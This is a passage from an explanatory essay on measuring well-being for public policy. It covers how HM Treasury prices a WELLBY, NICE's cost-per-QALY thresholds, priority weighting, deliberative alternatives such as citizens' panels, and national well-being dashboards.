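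| Expected total loss | 6,000 | 3,000 |

Thoma sees an intuitive case for spreading the risk, even though doing so will almost certainly harm more people. An official might try to justify spreading it with a rule, invented here, that counts any individual loss above 1 WELLBY three times. If the official applies the rule to expected losses, the concentrated risk counts as 9,000 and the spread risk still counts as 6,000, so she spreads the risk. If she applies it to the losses people eventually suffer, every victim's loss counts three times. The spread risk then counts as 18,000 and the concentrated risk as 9,000, so she concentrates the risk.

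Ordinary prioritarian weights are unlikely to favour spreading the risk, whether they are applied before or after it resolves. Suppose everyone can otherwise expect 300 WELLBYs over the rest of their lives. Someone with an expected loss of 3 still expects 297, which is hardly worse than anyone else, so the square root gives that loss almost no extra weight. Even before the risk resolves, spreading it lowers the score by about 173, while concentrating it lowers the score by about 87. A prioritarian would prefer spreading the risk only if she valued the WELLBYs between 297 and 300 more than twice as much, on average, as a WELLBY at 300.

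Anyone who wants to spread the risk therefore probably objects to unequal risk for its own sake. Thoma concludes that such a person must consider who faces the risks as well as how well-being turns out. The example also depends on how the 1,000 people are chosen. If the government picked them by a fair lottery, everyone's risk before the draw would be 0.001%, half the risk under the other policy.

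### What the number has already decided

To add up weighted WELLBYs, an analyst has to decide what well-being is, whether anything else matters, how much extra weight the worst off get and when to apply it. Thoma points out that reasonable, well-informed people disagree about all of this. Politicians have to answer these questions too, but voters can remove them from office. If social scientists answer the questions while building the metric and present the result as a scientific finding, a minister may find it hard to reject, and the public may not notice that anyone made a moral choice.

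In *Why public policy shouldn't be guided by master numbers*, Alexandrova (2022) similarly objects to any indicator meant to combine everything we care about. Suppose a town is deciding whether to fund a public library, and the data suggest that it would make residents better informed but harm their mental health. An expert offers to spare the town a difficult debate by estimating the library's effect in WELLBYs. Alexandrova argues that the estimate can't replace the debate, because life satisfaction ratings don't measure how much residents, as citizens, value an informed town.

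Supporters of the WELLBY reply that fallible evidence is better than none, and that it helps to know which policy produces the most WELLBYs even if other things matter too. Alexandrova accepts that these are pragmatic judgements and doesn't claim to know whether the WELLBY is the least bad measure. Her argument is strongest against a town that looks only at the WELLBY total. If the council published the effects on knowledge and mental health alongside the WELLBY estimate, residents could see the conflict and argue about it.

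In *Respecting the subject in wellbeing public policy*, Fabian, Alexandrova and colleagues (2022) criticise what they call the social planner perspective, in which a planner stands outside society, picks a measure of welfare and recommends whatever raises it most. Under this approach, citizens elect the government and answer surveys, but they have no say in what the surveys measure. Frijters and colleagues defended life satisfaction as a measure that respects citizens' agency, so the two sides disagree about whether rating their own lives gives citizens enough of a say.

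Fabian and colleagues also doubt that the planner knows enough. An extra visit to a family doctor does more good if the hospital has beds and the patient can afford the medicine, so the visit's average effect on life satisfaction may be a poor guide to its effect in a particular town. People also react to being studied. One study found that happier call-centre workers are more productive, but if managers introduced a well-being scheme for that reason, the staff might see it as a ploy to get more work out of them, and be less happy as a result. These are good reasons to test policies locally, but they don't count against maximising well-being as such, because a careful planner could allow for them.

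### Would a democratic metric be enough?

One solution would be to let citizens make all the value judgements that go into the metric. Thoma thinks this would be a huge undertaking, and doubts that it would produce anything like a total of WELLBYs. Some evidence suggests that many people think no number of small burdens can outweigh a very large one. Adding up WELLBYs doesn't allow for this, since enough headaches would outweigh a life.

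Even a metric that most citizens chose would put the rest at a disadvantage. Thoma, in *Social Science, Policy and Democracy*, gives the example of a family that lets its children vote on where to go on holiday. Most of the children care only about ice cream, but one wants to swim. If the parents provide a dossier only on ice cream because that is what the majority wants, the swimmer can't tell which destination would suit her or suggest a compromise. The majority may be entitled to choose the destination, but not to have the dossier cover only what interests them.

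Thoma's main real-world example is inflation. The British consumer price index weights each household in proportion to its spending, so rich households' purchases affect it more. Suppose one household spends £4,000 a month and its prices rise by 5%, while another spends £1,000 and its prices rise by 15%. Inflation is 7% if weighted by spending and 10% if each household counts equally. Both figures are valid, but anti-poverty campaigners who had only the 7% figure would struggle to show how badly the lower-spending household was doing. In 2022, after such complaints, the Office for National Statistics announced plans for indices that count households equally and track the cheapest groceries.

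Thoma therefore wants statisticians to publish several metrics, or one that people can adjust. New Zealand's dashboard reports twelve aspects of life without combining them. The OECD's Better Life Index lets users set their own weights for eleven aspects and see how the ranking of countries changes.

A dashboard can also leave out things that matter, and the more it includes, the harder it is to use. Having several figures also makes it easier to pick a convenient one, as when a firm cites a low inflation rate to hold down wages and a high one to raise prices. Thoma thinks people could easily detect this if everyone could see all the indices. That may be optimistic, because someone still has to check, and the firm's workers have less time to do so than its accountants. Thoma accepts that an agency may need to keep to one metric for consistency. A health service that switched between measures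 of healthy life could treat similar patients differently for no good reason. But other researchers can still publish alternatives, so that citizens can argue for a change.

### What every reasonable weighting supports

If citizens' weights differ, officials can look for comparisons that give the same result under all of them. *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (Sen, 1970) developed this idea for comparisons of well-being between people. Economists had usually assumed that such comparisons are either exact or impossible, and Sen studied the cases in between. In a Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) gives the example of the emperor Nero, who surely gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost. Suppose, for illustration, that Nero gained 10 units of well-being and 100,000 others lost 1 unit each. The fire made things worse overall unless a unit of Nero's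 well-being counts for at least 10,000 units of anyone else's, so we can be sure of the answer without knowing the exact rate.

The same method can help when citizens disagree about how much priority to give the worse off. Suppose three policies would leave three equally large groups with these levels of well-being:

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Plain sum | Sum of square roots | Sum of −1/W |
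|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 6 | 7 | 17 | 7.10 | −0.56 |
| Q | 2 | 6 | 10 | 18 | 7.03 | −0.77 |
| R | 3 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 7.38 | −0.59 |

A citizen who uses the plain sum prefers R, then Q, then P. One who uses the square root prefers R, then P, then Q. One who uses −1/W, which gives the worst off much more priority, prefers P, then R, then Q. All three agree that R is better than Q, although group 3 would do better under Q. Officials can therefore reject Q as long as R is available.

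They agree because the worst-off group is better off under R than under Q, the two worst-off groups together have more well-being, and so do all three. Whenever this is true, every citizen who thinks more well-being is better, and never gives a gain less weight because the person is worse off, will prefer R. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, derive a criterion of this kind from general principles, including one that favours moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one. They interpret the resulting range of functions as disagreement about how much inequality matters.

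The method must limit which weights are admissible. A citizen who cared only about group 3 would prefer Q to R, and if officials had to respect her weights, the method could not settle any of the comparisons. Excluding her is easy to defend because she gives no weight to most people. It is harder to decide whether to exclude a citizen who would give up almost anything to protect a particular wetland.

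It also doesn't settle whether P or R is better. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, compares a similar problem to that of Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it couldn't tell which was better. The ass should have eaten either one, and officials should likewise choose a policy rather than do nothing. But unlike the ass, each citizen in the example has a definite view about which option is better. Two of the three prefer R, so a majority vote would select it. That would settle what to do, but it would give the third citizen no reason to change her mind about which policy is better.

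### A town on a lake

People who disagree about values often disagree about facts too. In *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, Lempert and Turner (2020) use robust decision making, a method designed for situations where people don't know or can't agree on how likely different futures are. Analysts run a computer model many times to see which policies do reasonably well across a wide range of futures, instead of predicting one future and finding the best policy for it.

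*Decision Support for Wicked Problems* (Lempert, 2021) describes an imaginary town beside a clean lake. The town is considering a development that would help some residents but could pollute the water and harm others. Nobody knows how much pollution the lake can take before it deteriorates suddenly. The town can choose a target for pollution, how strictly to regulate if it misses the target, how to respond to early warnings and how much job training to offer. Its residents hold three worldviews, which risk researchers call hierarchist, egalitarian and individualist. Very roughly, hierarchists trust expert regulation, egalitarians worry most about harm to nature and vulnerable people, and individualists want to leave people free to do business.

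The analysts first look for a good strategy for each worldview, using its own goals and assumptions. They then ask how far each strategy falls short by the standards of the other worldviews, and call the shortfall regret. Finally, they search for new strategies that do fairly well by everyone's standards. One idea that was more acceptable to egalitarians was to regulate at a constant level until the development became clean enough. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

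| Strategy | Regret for hierarchists | Regret for egalitarians | Regret for individualists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for hierarchists | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Best for egalitarians | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Best for individualists | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Compromise | 2 | 2 | 3 |

No group has a regret of more than 3 under the compromise, while each of the other strategies leaves some group with a regret of at least 4. Residents can also see from the table what they are asking of each other, which they couldn't learn from a single total.

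But calling the compromise best assumes that 3 units of regret for individualists are less serious than 4 for egalitarians, which raises the same problem as comparing Ann's well-being with Ben's. Analysts can use the method to find strategies nobody had thought of, but to choose between them they still have to judge whose losses are worse.

### Agreement without shared reasons

People can sometimes agree on a policy without agreeing on why it is good. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. An angler might vote to restore a wetland for the fish, a birdwatcher because she thinks nature matters for its own sake, and an insurer because it would reduce flooding.

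*On Decision-Analytical Support for Wicked Policy Issues* (Linnerooth-Bayer, 2021) describes a three-year attempt to reach such a compromise in a small Italian town at risk of landslides. Researchers interviewed 43 people and sorted their views into three accounts of the problem. The first was that overdevelopment of the mountain was to blame and the town should create parks and organic gardens. The second was that heavier rain was to blame and the town should build concrete barriers. The third was that the town had limited money and should use cost-benefit analysis, which might mean moving a few homes. People joined the group whose account they found most convincing and revised that account together. Each group then designed a plan with technical experts, and the groups negotiated a combination of measures.

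Linnerooth-Bayer thinks such compromises last because nobody has to give up their values. When deliberation leads people to a shared view, they typically go back to their old one once they are among friends and colleagues again. The Italian case is encouraging, but the commentary doesn't compare it with a similar town that used another method. Linnerooth-Bayer believes that Lempert and Turner's analysis could have helped the final negotiation, but wonders whether such complicated tools might keep some people from taking part.

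Agreement without shared reasons can be fragile in another way. If engineers found a cheaper way to prevent floods, the insurer would no longer have a reason to support the wetland. Such agreement also gives officials little guidance about the next decision, since the three supporters may disagree about a forest where nobody fishes.

### Citizens as co-authors

Fabian and colleagues want citizens to help define well-being and design the policies that promote it. They call this co-production. Citizens contribute their values and their experience of local life, practitioners know what is feasible, and academics check the logic and the measurements. One example involved Turn2us, a British charity for people in financial hardship. The researchers' procedure began with a broad survey of which issues mattered to people. A working group then studied those issues in depth, and other interested people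 commented on its conclusions at a workshop. Finally, the researchers used a second survey to check whether a wider group accepted the conclusions.

In the Turn2us project, staff warned that people in urgent need would give up on a long questionnaire and go without help, a risk an academic might not have considered. A participant questioned the use of life satisfaction because she had once thought the domestic abuse she suffered was normal and nothing to be dissatisfied about. Her experience illustrates the problem Sen raised about people who have learned to expect very little. Co-production can also miss such cases, because someone who still thinks her abuse is normal may not mention it in a working group.

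Measures that suit one community are hard to compare with those of another. Some Indigenous groups in Australia, for example, wanted to measure how good the fishing had recently been at local water holes. Coyle, Fabian and colleagues (2023), in *Is it time to reboot welfare economics?*, suggest that we shouldn't be too quick to put the requirements of cost-benefit analysis ahead of what matters to people. But a finance ministry has to compare communities when it divides a budget between them. Fabian and colleagues hope officials could gradually build a national index from the values that local measures have in common, though this would lose some of the local detail that made those measures attractive.

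Local control can also harm outsiders. Residents who block new housing, for example, may harm people who would like to move to the area but have no vote there. Fabian and colleagues reply that practitioners, experts and other affected people should take part too, and they expect residents to change their minds during the process. They also accept that central analysis suits some large-scale matters, such as defence and national statistics, and that a participatory process is too slow and expensive for minor decisions.

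For a few important questions, governments have set up citizens' panels or assemblies, whose members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. The best-known are Ireland's. Fabian and colleagues say that these led to changes, such as the repeal of the constitutional ban on abortion, that ordinary policy-making could not have achieved. It is hard to know what would have happened without them, but the case shows that a panel can deal with a deeply divisive question. Voters made the final decision in a referendum, so the panel didn't have to speak for everyone.

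Consulting people doesn't always give them influence. In 2010 and 2011 the Office for National Statistics asked the British public what mattered to them. According to Fabian and colleagues, analysts concentrated on the boxes people had ticked, in categories that experts had chosen, and almost entirely overlooked what people wrote in their own words. To prevent this, a government can commit to explaining publicly how it used each recommendation.

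### How reliable is judgement?

All these alternatives leave more to judgement than a single total does. Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that a purely qualitative discussion can't evaluate trade-offs rigorously. A doctor may know that aggressive treatment prevents more illness than watchful waiting and causes more side effects. To choose well, she also needs to know how large both effects are. A panel lacks the same information if it knows only that a library will inform people and harm their mental health.

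There is good evidence that people's judgement is unreliable even when they have the relevant facts. In 2000 the psychologist William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about people's health and behaviour with those of a fixed rule or formula. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts did substantially better in only a small minority of the studies. Judgement about policies can be badly wrong too. Many people believed that "scared straight", a programme for delinquent teenagers, reduced crime, until a randomised trial found that the programme increased crime.

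These are strong reasons to use formulas and trials to predict what a policy will do, but weaker reasons to let a formula choose the policy. The studies could check each prediction against what later happened, but nobody can check in that way whether need should count for more than benefit. Nielsen and Rigotti found that people often reverse their own choices between simple gambles. A formula would avoid that inconsistency by applying the same weights every time, but if the weights were bad, it would keep repeating the same mistake.

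Judgement is also open to lobbying. A well-organised group can persuade a minister that its case is special, and she can give in more easily if she never has to say how much weight she gave each goal. Critics of official discretion have long pointed out that officials also have interests of their own. Putting numbers on the weights makes these influences harder to hide, but it doesn't prevent lobbying. The flood barrier ranked above or below the mental health service depending on the neutral point, so a construction company would have good reason to lobby over that figure. If it succeeded, the change would affect every project that saves lives, and few voters would notice.

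Analysts can quantify a policy's effects even when citizens don't share one set of values. Manski quotes the economist Paul Samuelson, who thought economists could legitimately work out the consequences of value judgements they didn't share. An analyst can calculate which scheme is best under each of several sets of weights and leave the choice to an elected council or a panel. She can also report uncertain effects as ranges. Manski complains that policy analysts often give exact predictions that their data can't support.

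Whoever makes the final judgement can record it in a form that others can challenge. Suppose the authority chooses scheme A over B and publishes the scores, its reasons and the fact that A comes first only if health has a weight above 0.54. Two years later, using the same scales, it rejects a health scheme that would be best at any weight above 0.4. People who would have benefited can now ask what changed. The authority may have a good answer, such as that voters have elected a council with different priorities. If it doesn't, it has been inconsistent in the same way as the council that introduced the speed limit but refused to build the crossings. People need the numbers to show this, but they don't need to agree with the authority about how much health matters.

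## What do governments do in practice?

No national government chooses all its policies by their total WELLBYs. Britain has some of the tools to do so, including an official Treasury price for a WELLBY, but its ministers may approve a project whose measured costs exceed its measured benefits. The table compares British practice with three other arrangements.

| Arrangement | What officials try to maximise | What they leave to judgement |
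|---|---|---|
| UK spending appraisal | Social value, as far as they can price it | Objectives, unpriced effects, risk, and who gains and loses |
| New medicines in England | QALYs for the money | Uncertainty, rarity, severity and unequal access to health |
| National dashboards | Nothing | How much each indicator matters |
| New Zealand's well-being budgets | Nothing | Which priorities to fund, and how generously |

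### How the Treasury prices a WELLBY

In its 2021 guidance, HM Treasury worked out the value of a WELLBY in two ways. The first starts from the official value of a QALY, which was £60,000 in 2014 prices, or £70,158 in 2019 prices. A year in full health is worth one QALY, and a year no better than death is worth none. People with no health problems have an average life satisfaction of about 8, and the Treasury assumed that a life no better than death scores 1. A QALY is then worth seven WELLBYs, so one WELLBY is worth

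£70,158 ÷ (8 − 1) = £10,023

The score of 1 is the weakest figure in this calculation. A small British survey put the neutral point, at which people are indifferent between living and dying, at about 2. The Treasury thought this was too high, because far more people report a satisfaction of 2 or lower than take their own lives. That argument is doubtful, since someone who finds life not worth living may still have a family to think of, or hope that things will improve. A WELLBY would be worth £11,693 with a neutral point of 2, and £23,386 with a neutral point of 5. The choice therefore affects the money value of every well-being gain, even from policies that save no lives.

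The second method uses income. The economist Daniel Fujiwara estimated how much life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, and the Treasury converted the result to 1.96 points on a 0-to-10 scale. On this estimate, doubling someone's income raises their satisfaction by about 1.4 points. If a person earns M pounds a year, the rate at which they would exchange income for satisfaction is M/1.96 pounds per point. For average earnings of £30,673, that gives

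£30,673 ÷ 1.96 = £15,649

If income had only half this effect on satisfaction, the value would double to about £31,300. The Treasury rounded its two results to £10,000 and £16,000 and recommended the midpoint, £13,000, in 2019 prices.

By the second method, a point of satisfaction would be worth £7,653 to someone who earns £15,000 and £30,612 to someone who earns £60,000. The Treasury uses the same value for everybody on grounds of equity, because officials would otherwise count a point for the richer person four times as much as a point for the poorer one.

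Suppose a programme raises the life satisfaction of 1,000 people by 0.2 points for two years. It produces 1,000 × 0.2 × 2 = 400 WELLBYs, worth £5.2 million at the official central value, £4 million at the lowest and £6.4 million at the highest. If the programme costs £4.5 million in the same prices, its benefits are 1.16 times its costs at the central value, but only 0.89 times at the lowest. The value chosen for a WELLBY can therefore determine whether the programme seems worth the money, even if everyone agrees about its effects.

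A fixed price also works less well for large changes. On the income method, someone with average earnings would give up about £12,300 to gain a point of satisfaction for a year, but would need about £20,400 to make up for losing one, because each pound matters more to people when they have less. The Treasury suggests checking for this when a policy changes someone's satisfaction by more than about half a point.

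### When officials may use it

Officials are supposed to value only some effects in WELLBYs. If the government already has a method for valuing an effect, such as an illness, a crime or air pollution, the Treasury tells them to use that. Otherwise they should look for a market price, then for evidence from how people behave, and only then turn to well-being data. They also need good evidence that the policy causes the change in well-being. The Treasury warns that life satisfaction is unlikely to reflect a slight improvement in road safety, and that it is a poor measure of the value people put on things they never use, such as a remote wetland.

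An official comparing the flood barrier with the mental health service would therefore probably use the UK government's standard value for small reductions in the risk of death to value the lives the barrier saves. She might use WELLBYs for the patients. She would then add up pounds that came from different methods, and the ranking could depend on which method she used for which effect.

An invented example in the guidance combines well-being data with other values. Of 10,000 young people who start a programme, 4,000 complete it, and their satisfaction rises by 0.4 points for a year, a gain worth £20.8 million. The programme also gets 200 participants into jobs they would not otherwise have had. Each gains £10,456 a year after losing benefits, and the government saves £6,600 in benefit payments. Being in work also raises satisfaction by 0.46 points, worth £5,980, beyond the effect of the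 income. The gains from employment total £4.6 million a year. But the participants are poor, so officials may give their extra income a weight of 2.4, which raises this figure to £7.5 million. Even then, WELLBYs account for £22 million of the £28.3 million in gains, counting one year of employment. The total excludes the benefit to the participants' families because the Treasury had no suitable evidence for valuing it in money.

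The government now calculates such weights by dividing the national median income by the group's median income and raising the result to the power of 1.3. An extra pound for a group with half the national median income counts as about £2.46. Officials must show the totals with and without the weights, so a minister can see how much the weights change them.

Layard's rule applies most directly when well-being is a policy's only aim. The Treasury compares two imaginary programmes for patients in deprived areas. One costs £2,000 per person, or about £3,200 per WELLBY, and the other costs £550 per person, or £1,000 per WELLBY. Officials can prefer the second without assigning a monetary value to a WELLBY. But they can't use this comparison to judge whether either programme is a better use of the money than a new road.

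### Optimising by judgement

The UK government's 2026 *Green Book* describes value for money both as the extent to which a proposal "optimises social value within a constrained budget" and as a balanced judgement. Social value includes everything that affects the well-being of UK residents, from prosperity and health to justice and national security. The first description alone would be close to a single objective.

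One way to reconcile the two is to treat social value as a single quantity that officials can price only in part, and the minister's judgement as an estimate of the rest. Suppose there are two possible designs for a water company's new treatment works. The first has benefits of £20 million and costs of £16 million. The second has benefits of £18 million and costs of £20 million, but is much harder to sabotage, and nobody can price the extra security. The second design is better only if that security is worth more than £6 million. The government calls this figure a switching value and tells officials to explain whether the true value is likely to be that high. A minister who chooses the second design on this basis is still trying to maximise one total.

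Other rules don't fit this interpretation. An option that fails to meet a proposal's objectives cannot be value for money, however much social value it would create, and politicians usually set the objectives. If the objective is to protect a town from floods, a mental health service can't be shortlisted. Officials are also only allowed to use benefit-cost ratios to compare options that serve the same objectives. They can use the ratio to choose between two flood barriers, but not to decide whether the next £10 million should go to flood protection or mental health, the comparison Layard most wants governments to make.

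This restriction makes sense because the main benefit of a defence project is usually security, which has no price, so a low ratio is little help in judging whether the project is better than a railway. But ministers still have to divide the budget between defence and railways, and if they do this without comparing what each would achieve, they can repeat the mistake of the council that introduced the speed limit and refused to build the crossings. Officials optimise within an objective and ministers choose between objectives, so the government has a quantity to maximise in parts of its budget but not across the whole.

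### No pass marks

The rules on ratios followed a review the Chancellor announced in January 2025, after complaints that the Treasury's methods kept investment out of regions beyond London and the south-east. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) reports that users of the guidance complained that some projects could get funding only if their benefit-cost ratio was above a fixed level, such as 1 or 2. They said this turned the ratio into a target, so project teams spent their time looking for benefits they could price. This is the problem Goodhart described, but here the target is measured in money rather than life satisfaction.

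The government now tells officials not to reject a proposal because its benefit-cost ratio is below a particular number. Even a ratio below 1 can be acceptable if the unpriced benefits are large enough. A pass mark can also make the decision depend on how officials classify a harm. Suppose a road brings benefits of £21 million, costs £10 million to build and causes £1 million of damage through emissions. If officials count the damage as a cost, the ratio is 21/11, or 1.91. If they subtract it from the benefits, the ratio is 20/10, or exactly 2. The road's net benefit is £10 million either way, but with a pass mark of 2 it would fail on the first calculation and pass on the second.

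Another complaint was that officials appraise projects one at a time. Suppose a new station would cost £10 million and bring benefits of £8 million, and new homes beside it would cost £10 million and bring benefits of £9 million. Appraised separately, each looks like a poor investment. But people are keener to live near a station, and more passengers use a station with homes nearby, so together the projects might bring benefits of £26 million for £20 million. The Treasury is testing joint appraisals in Liverpool, Birmingham, Port Talbot and Plymouth. When projects increase each other's benefits, officials have a reason to calculate totals for whole packages, which is compatible with maximising one number.

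### A limited place for multi-criteria methods

The government calls simple weighting and scoring "multi-criteria analysis" and recommends against it because it "lacks an objective basis and can reduce transparency". It calls a version with swing weighting "multi-criteria decision analysis". Officials may use this version to cut a long list of options to a shortlist, with an expert running the process. For the shortlist, the government recommends cost-benefit analysis, or cost-effectiveness analysis if the main benefits have no price.

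The warning about simple scoring is sensible, but swing weights are judgements too, and it is odd to allow them early on and then leave them out of the final choice. In making that choice, the minister may have to weigh security against cost, and local benefits against national ones. Officials give her a table of each option's priced and unpriced effects, its cost to the public sector, its risks, and who gains and loses, but she doesn't have to say how much weight she gave to any of these. Published swing weights would be easier to challenge than a judgement she never spells out.

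The UK government combines the same two ideas in its guidance on evaluating policies after they have begun. In the *Magenta Book* (2026), it accepts a responsibility to maximise "public value and outcomes" for taxpayers' money. Yet the *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026) again describes value for money as a judgement that covers benefits and costs with no price. The new edition adds guidance on methods besides cost-benefit analysis, including rubrics, in which evaluators describe what would count as poor, adequate or excellent performance on each criterion. Writing these descriptions before seeing the results makes it harder for evaluators to adjust the standard to suit a favoured programme.

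### Has British guidance changed decisions?

A 2020 review concluded that government decisions often relied heavily on benefit-cost ratios. The Treasury changed its guidance, but people were making the same complaint five years later. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026) accepts that new guidance doesn't change decisions on its own. It says the new approach will shape investments such as Northern Powerhouse Rail, a planned set of rail improvements in the north of England, but it doesn't identify any project that ministers have already decided differently because of the 2026 rules.

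Outsiders can't easily check, because the government has published very few of the business cases in which officials set out their appraisals. Since June 2025, departments have had to publish them for major projects within four months of Treasury approval. A year later, five departments had published 14 between them, and some others had published none of the ones they should have. The 2025 review found no conclusive evidence that the Treasury's method favours particular regions. But the Treasury admits that, with so few business cases published, it is hard to show that the ratios are free of regional bias, or that any bias doesn't affect spending.

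Publishing the business case matters more now that projects don't have to reach a minimum benefit-cost ratio. A minister who approves a project with a ratio of 0.8 may have found a large benefit that nobody could price, or may want to please voters in a marginal constituency. The public can't tell which without seeing the business case. Careful judgement also requires staff. In a 2018 survey, only 18% of local authorities had a dedicated team for data and analytics, and in 2021 about 80% used outside help for transport modelling and economic appraisal. In many places, consultants may therefore make some of the choices that the guidance leaves to officials.

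There is even less evidence about the WELLBY. The Treasury's report on the first year of reforms doesn't mention it. According to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, in June 2026 whether she planned to update the well-being guidance. She replied that the new *Green Book* reaffirms the importance of considering well-being, but did not announce an update. Officials still have a method for pricing well-being, but it is unclear how often the result affects ministers' decisions.

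A change in the discount rate could have a larger effect than the WELLBY. An independent review has recommended lowering the main rate from 3.5% to 3%, and in June 2026 the Treasury was still considering its response. At 3%, a benefit thirty years away would keep 41% of its value instead of 36%, which would help projects such as railways and reservoirs. Officials already discount effects on life and health at 1.5%.

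### A price for a year of health

NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, recommends which new medicines the National Health Service (NHS) in England should use. Its committees compare each medicine with current treatment:

cost per QALY = extra cost ÷ extra QALYs

If a medicine costs £18,000 more than current treatment and gives the patient 0.6 more QALYs, it costs £30,000 per QALY gained. NICE compares this figure with a threshold, which is now £25,000 to £35,000. The threshold was £20,000 to £30,000 until April 2026, and no government had changed it since NICE began 26 years earlier.

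According to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026), a medicine had to cost less than £20,000 per QALY under the old range for NICE to recommend it routinely. Between £20,000 and £30,000, the committee also considered factors such as how innovative the medicine was and how uncertain the evidence was. A medicine above £30,000 did not count as cost-effective.

Actual decisions were less strict. Dakin (2013) used NICE's past decisions to infer how much weight its committees gave to cost-effectiveness and to other factors. In the version of this study published in 2015, cost-effectiveness alone predicted 82% of the decisions up to 2011. NICE had a 25% chance of rejecting a treatment that cost £27,000 per QALY, a 50% chance at £40,000 and a 75% chance at £52,000. The committees would therefore probably accept a treatment at £35,000, well above the official range. The steady rise in the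 chance of rejection suggests they treated cost per QALY as a very important consideration rather than a fixed cutoff.

This is much stronger evidence of an effect on decisions than anyone has for the WELLBY. NICE's recommendations also have legal force, because the NHS must normally fund a recommended medicine within three months. NICE now recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates, but the threshold may still have a considerable effect by leading companies to lower their prices. Suppose a medicine gives 0.5 more QALYs than current treatment, and the company wants to charge £20,000 more, which is £40,000 per extra QALY. To get down to £30,000 per QALY, it must cut the extra charge to £15,000. If the committee will accept £35,000 per QALY, the company can charge £17,500 more. A higher threshold can therefore raise the price of medicines that NICE would have approved anyway.

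### What the QALY threshold leaves out

NICE accepts a higher cost per QALY for some patients than for others, which it would not do if it only wanted to produce as many QALYs as possible. For very rare diseases, its threshold ranges from £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, because it is hard to develop medicines, and to gather evidence about them, for so few patients. At the top of that range, the NHS spends as much on one QALY as on ten at £30,000 each. NICE can also accept higher prices for medicines that treat the most severe diseases or reduce health inequalities, as it did with a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease.

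These exceptions answer some of the objections to counting every QALY equally, and they are more open than an unexplained decision. But money spent on a rare disease can't pay for other treatments. The same trade-off applies to the standard threshold, which in theory should equal what the NHS has to spend elsewhere to produce a QALY. If other NHS care produces a QALY for £15,000, a medicine that costs £30 million and gives 1,000 QALYs uses money that could have produced 2,000.

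The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* reports that the increase accompanied a trade agreement, and that NICE says the new thresholds aim to support the life sciences industry and the wider economy. The government was not responding to new research on the value of a QALY. NICE expects to recommend three to five more medicines a year, on top of about 70. A critic quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds* argues that NHS patients will lose more than they gain. If so, wider economic benefits might still justify the change, but the QALY calculation does not include them.

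The British government uses two very different values for the same unit of health, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). In general appraisal a QALY was worth £70,158 in 2019 prices, but NICE will normally pay at most £35,000. The first figure reflects what people would pay for better health, and the second is meant to reflect what a limited NHS budget can buy. But a government that wanted to maximise total well-being would have a reason to move money into the NHS until the two values were closer together.

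The gap also appears when benefits are measured in WELLBYs. If a QALY is worth seven WELLBYs, as the Treasury assumes, NICE's threshold implies a price of about £3,600 to £5,000 per WELLBY. A programme that produced WELLBYs for £8,000 each would be good value by the Treasury's figures and poor value by NICE's.

### Dashboards

The Office for National Statistics has measured national well-being since 2011 without combining the results into one number. Its measures cover ten areas of life, including health, relationships, work, personal finances and the environment. They include objective facts, such as crime rates, and people's own reports, such as how lonely they feel. The Office has used about 60 indicators since a revision in 2023. Scotland has its own framework with 11 national outcomes, including human rights and culture.

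A single index is useful partly because people notice it. In 1990 the United Nations launched the Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. Amartya Sen, who helped to design it, had doubts about combining so much into one number. He later recalled that Mahbub ul Haq, the economist in charge, persuaded him that only a number as crude as national income could compete with it for attention.

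The index also shows that a single number can hide differences between countries' problems. It multiplies a country's scores for health, education and income, each from 0 to 1, and takes the cube root. A country that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 gets 0.69, and so does one that scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The first country's main problem is income, while the second also needs better schools, but a minister couldn't learn this from the index. In 2024, United Nations member states called for measures that go beyond national income, and they asked for a limited number of indicators rather than one.

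With a dashboard, the minister can see each problem but not how to trade one off against another. Counting how many indicators have improved amounts to using an index with arbitrary weights. If there are eight indicators for health and four for relationships, health counts twice as much, though nobody chose that weighting.

A dashboard also does not show what a policy has achieved, because it tracks only how the country is doing. If loneliness falls after a government opens community centres, something else may have caused the fall. It is hard to find a major British spending decision that ministers have attributed to a change in these indicators. The indicators may still influence which problems get attention, but that influence is difficult to measure.

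### New Zealand's well-being budgets

New Zealand's Labour-led government tried to connect its indicators to its spending. Its 2019 Wellbeing Budget set five priorities, including mental health, child well-being, and support for Māori and Pacific peoples. Ministers who wanted new money had to explain how their proposals would contribute to these priorities. The country's dashboard of twelve aspects of life informed the priorities, but the cabinet still had to decide how much to spend on each priority.

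The best-known result of New Zealand's well-being budget was a NZ$1.9 billion package for mental health. Only months earlier, a government inquiry had called for a major expansion of mental health services, and the government had accepted most of its recommendations, so an ordinary budget might have included much of the same money. Without a comparison group, we can't tell which proposals ministers would have funded under the old process. The evidence that well-being budgeting changed the country's spending is therefore thin, even in the case its supporters mention most often.

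In 2020 New Zealand's parliament changed the law on public finance to require governments to state the well-being objectives that guided each budget, and the Treasury to report on well-being at least every four years. A coalition led by the National Party took office in 2023, dropped the name "Wellbeing Budget" and focused its first budget, in 2024, on tax cuts and control of spending. The legal duties were still in force at that point, but they left each government free to choose its own objectives, so a finance minister could comply by arguing that lower taxes and less debt would improve people's lives.
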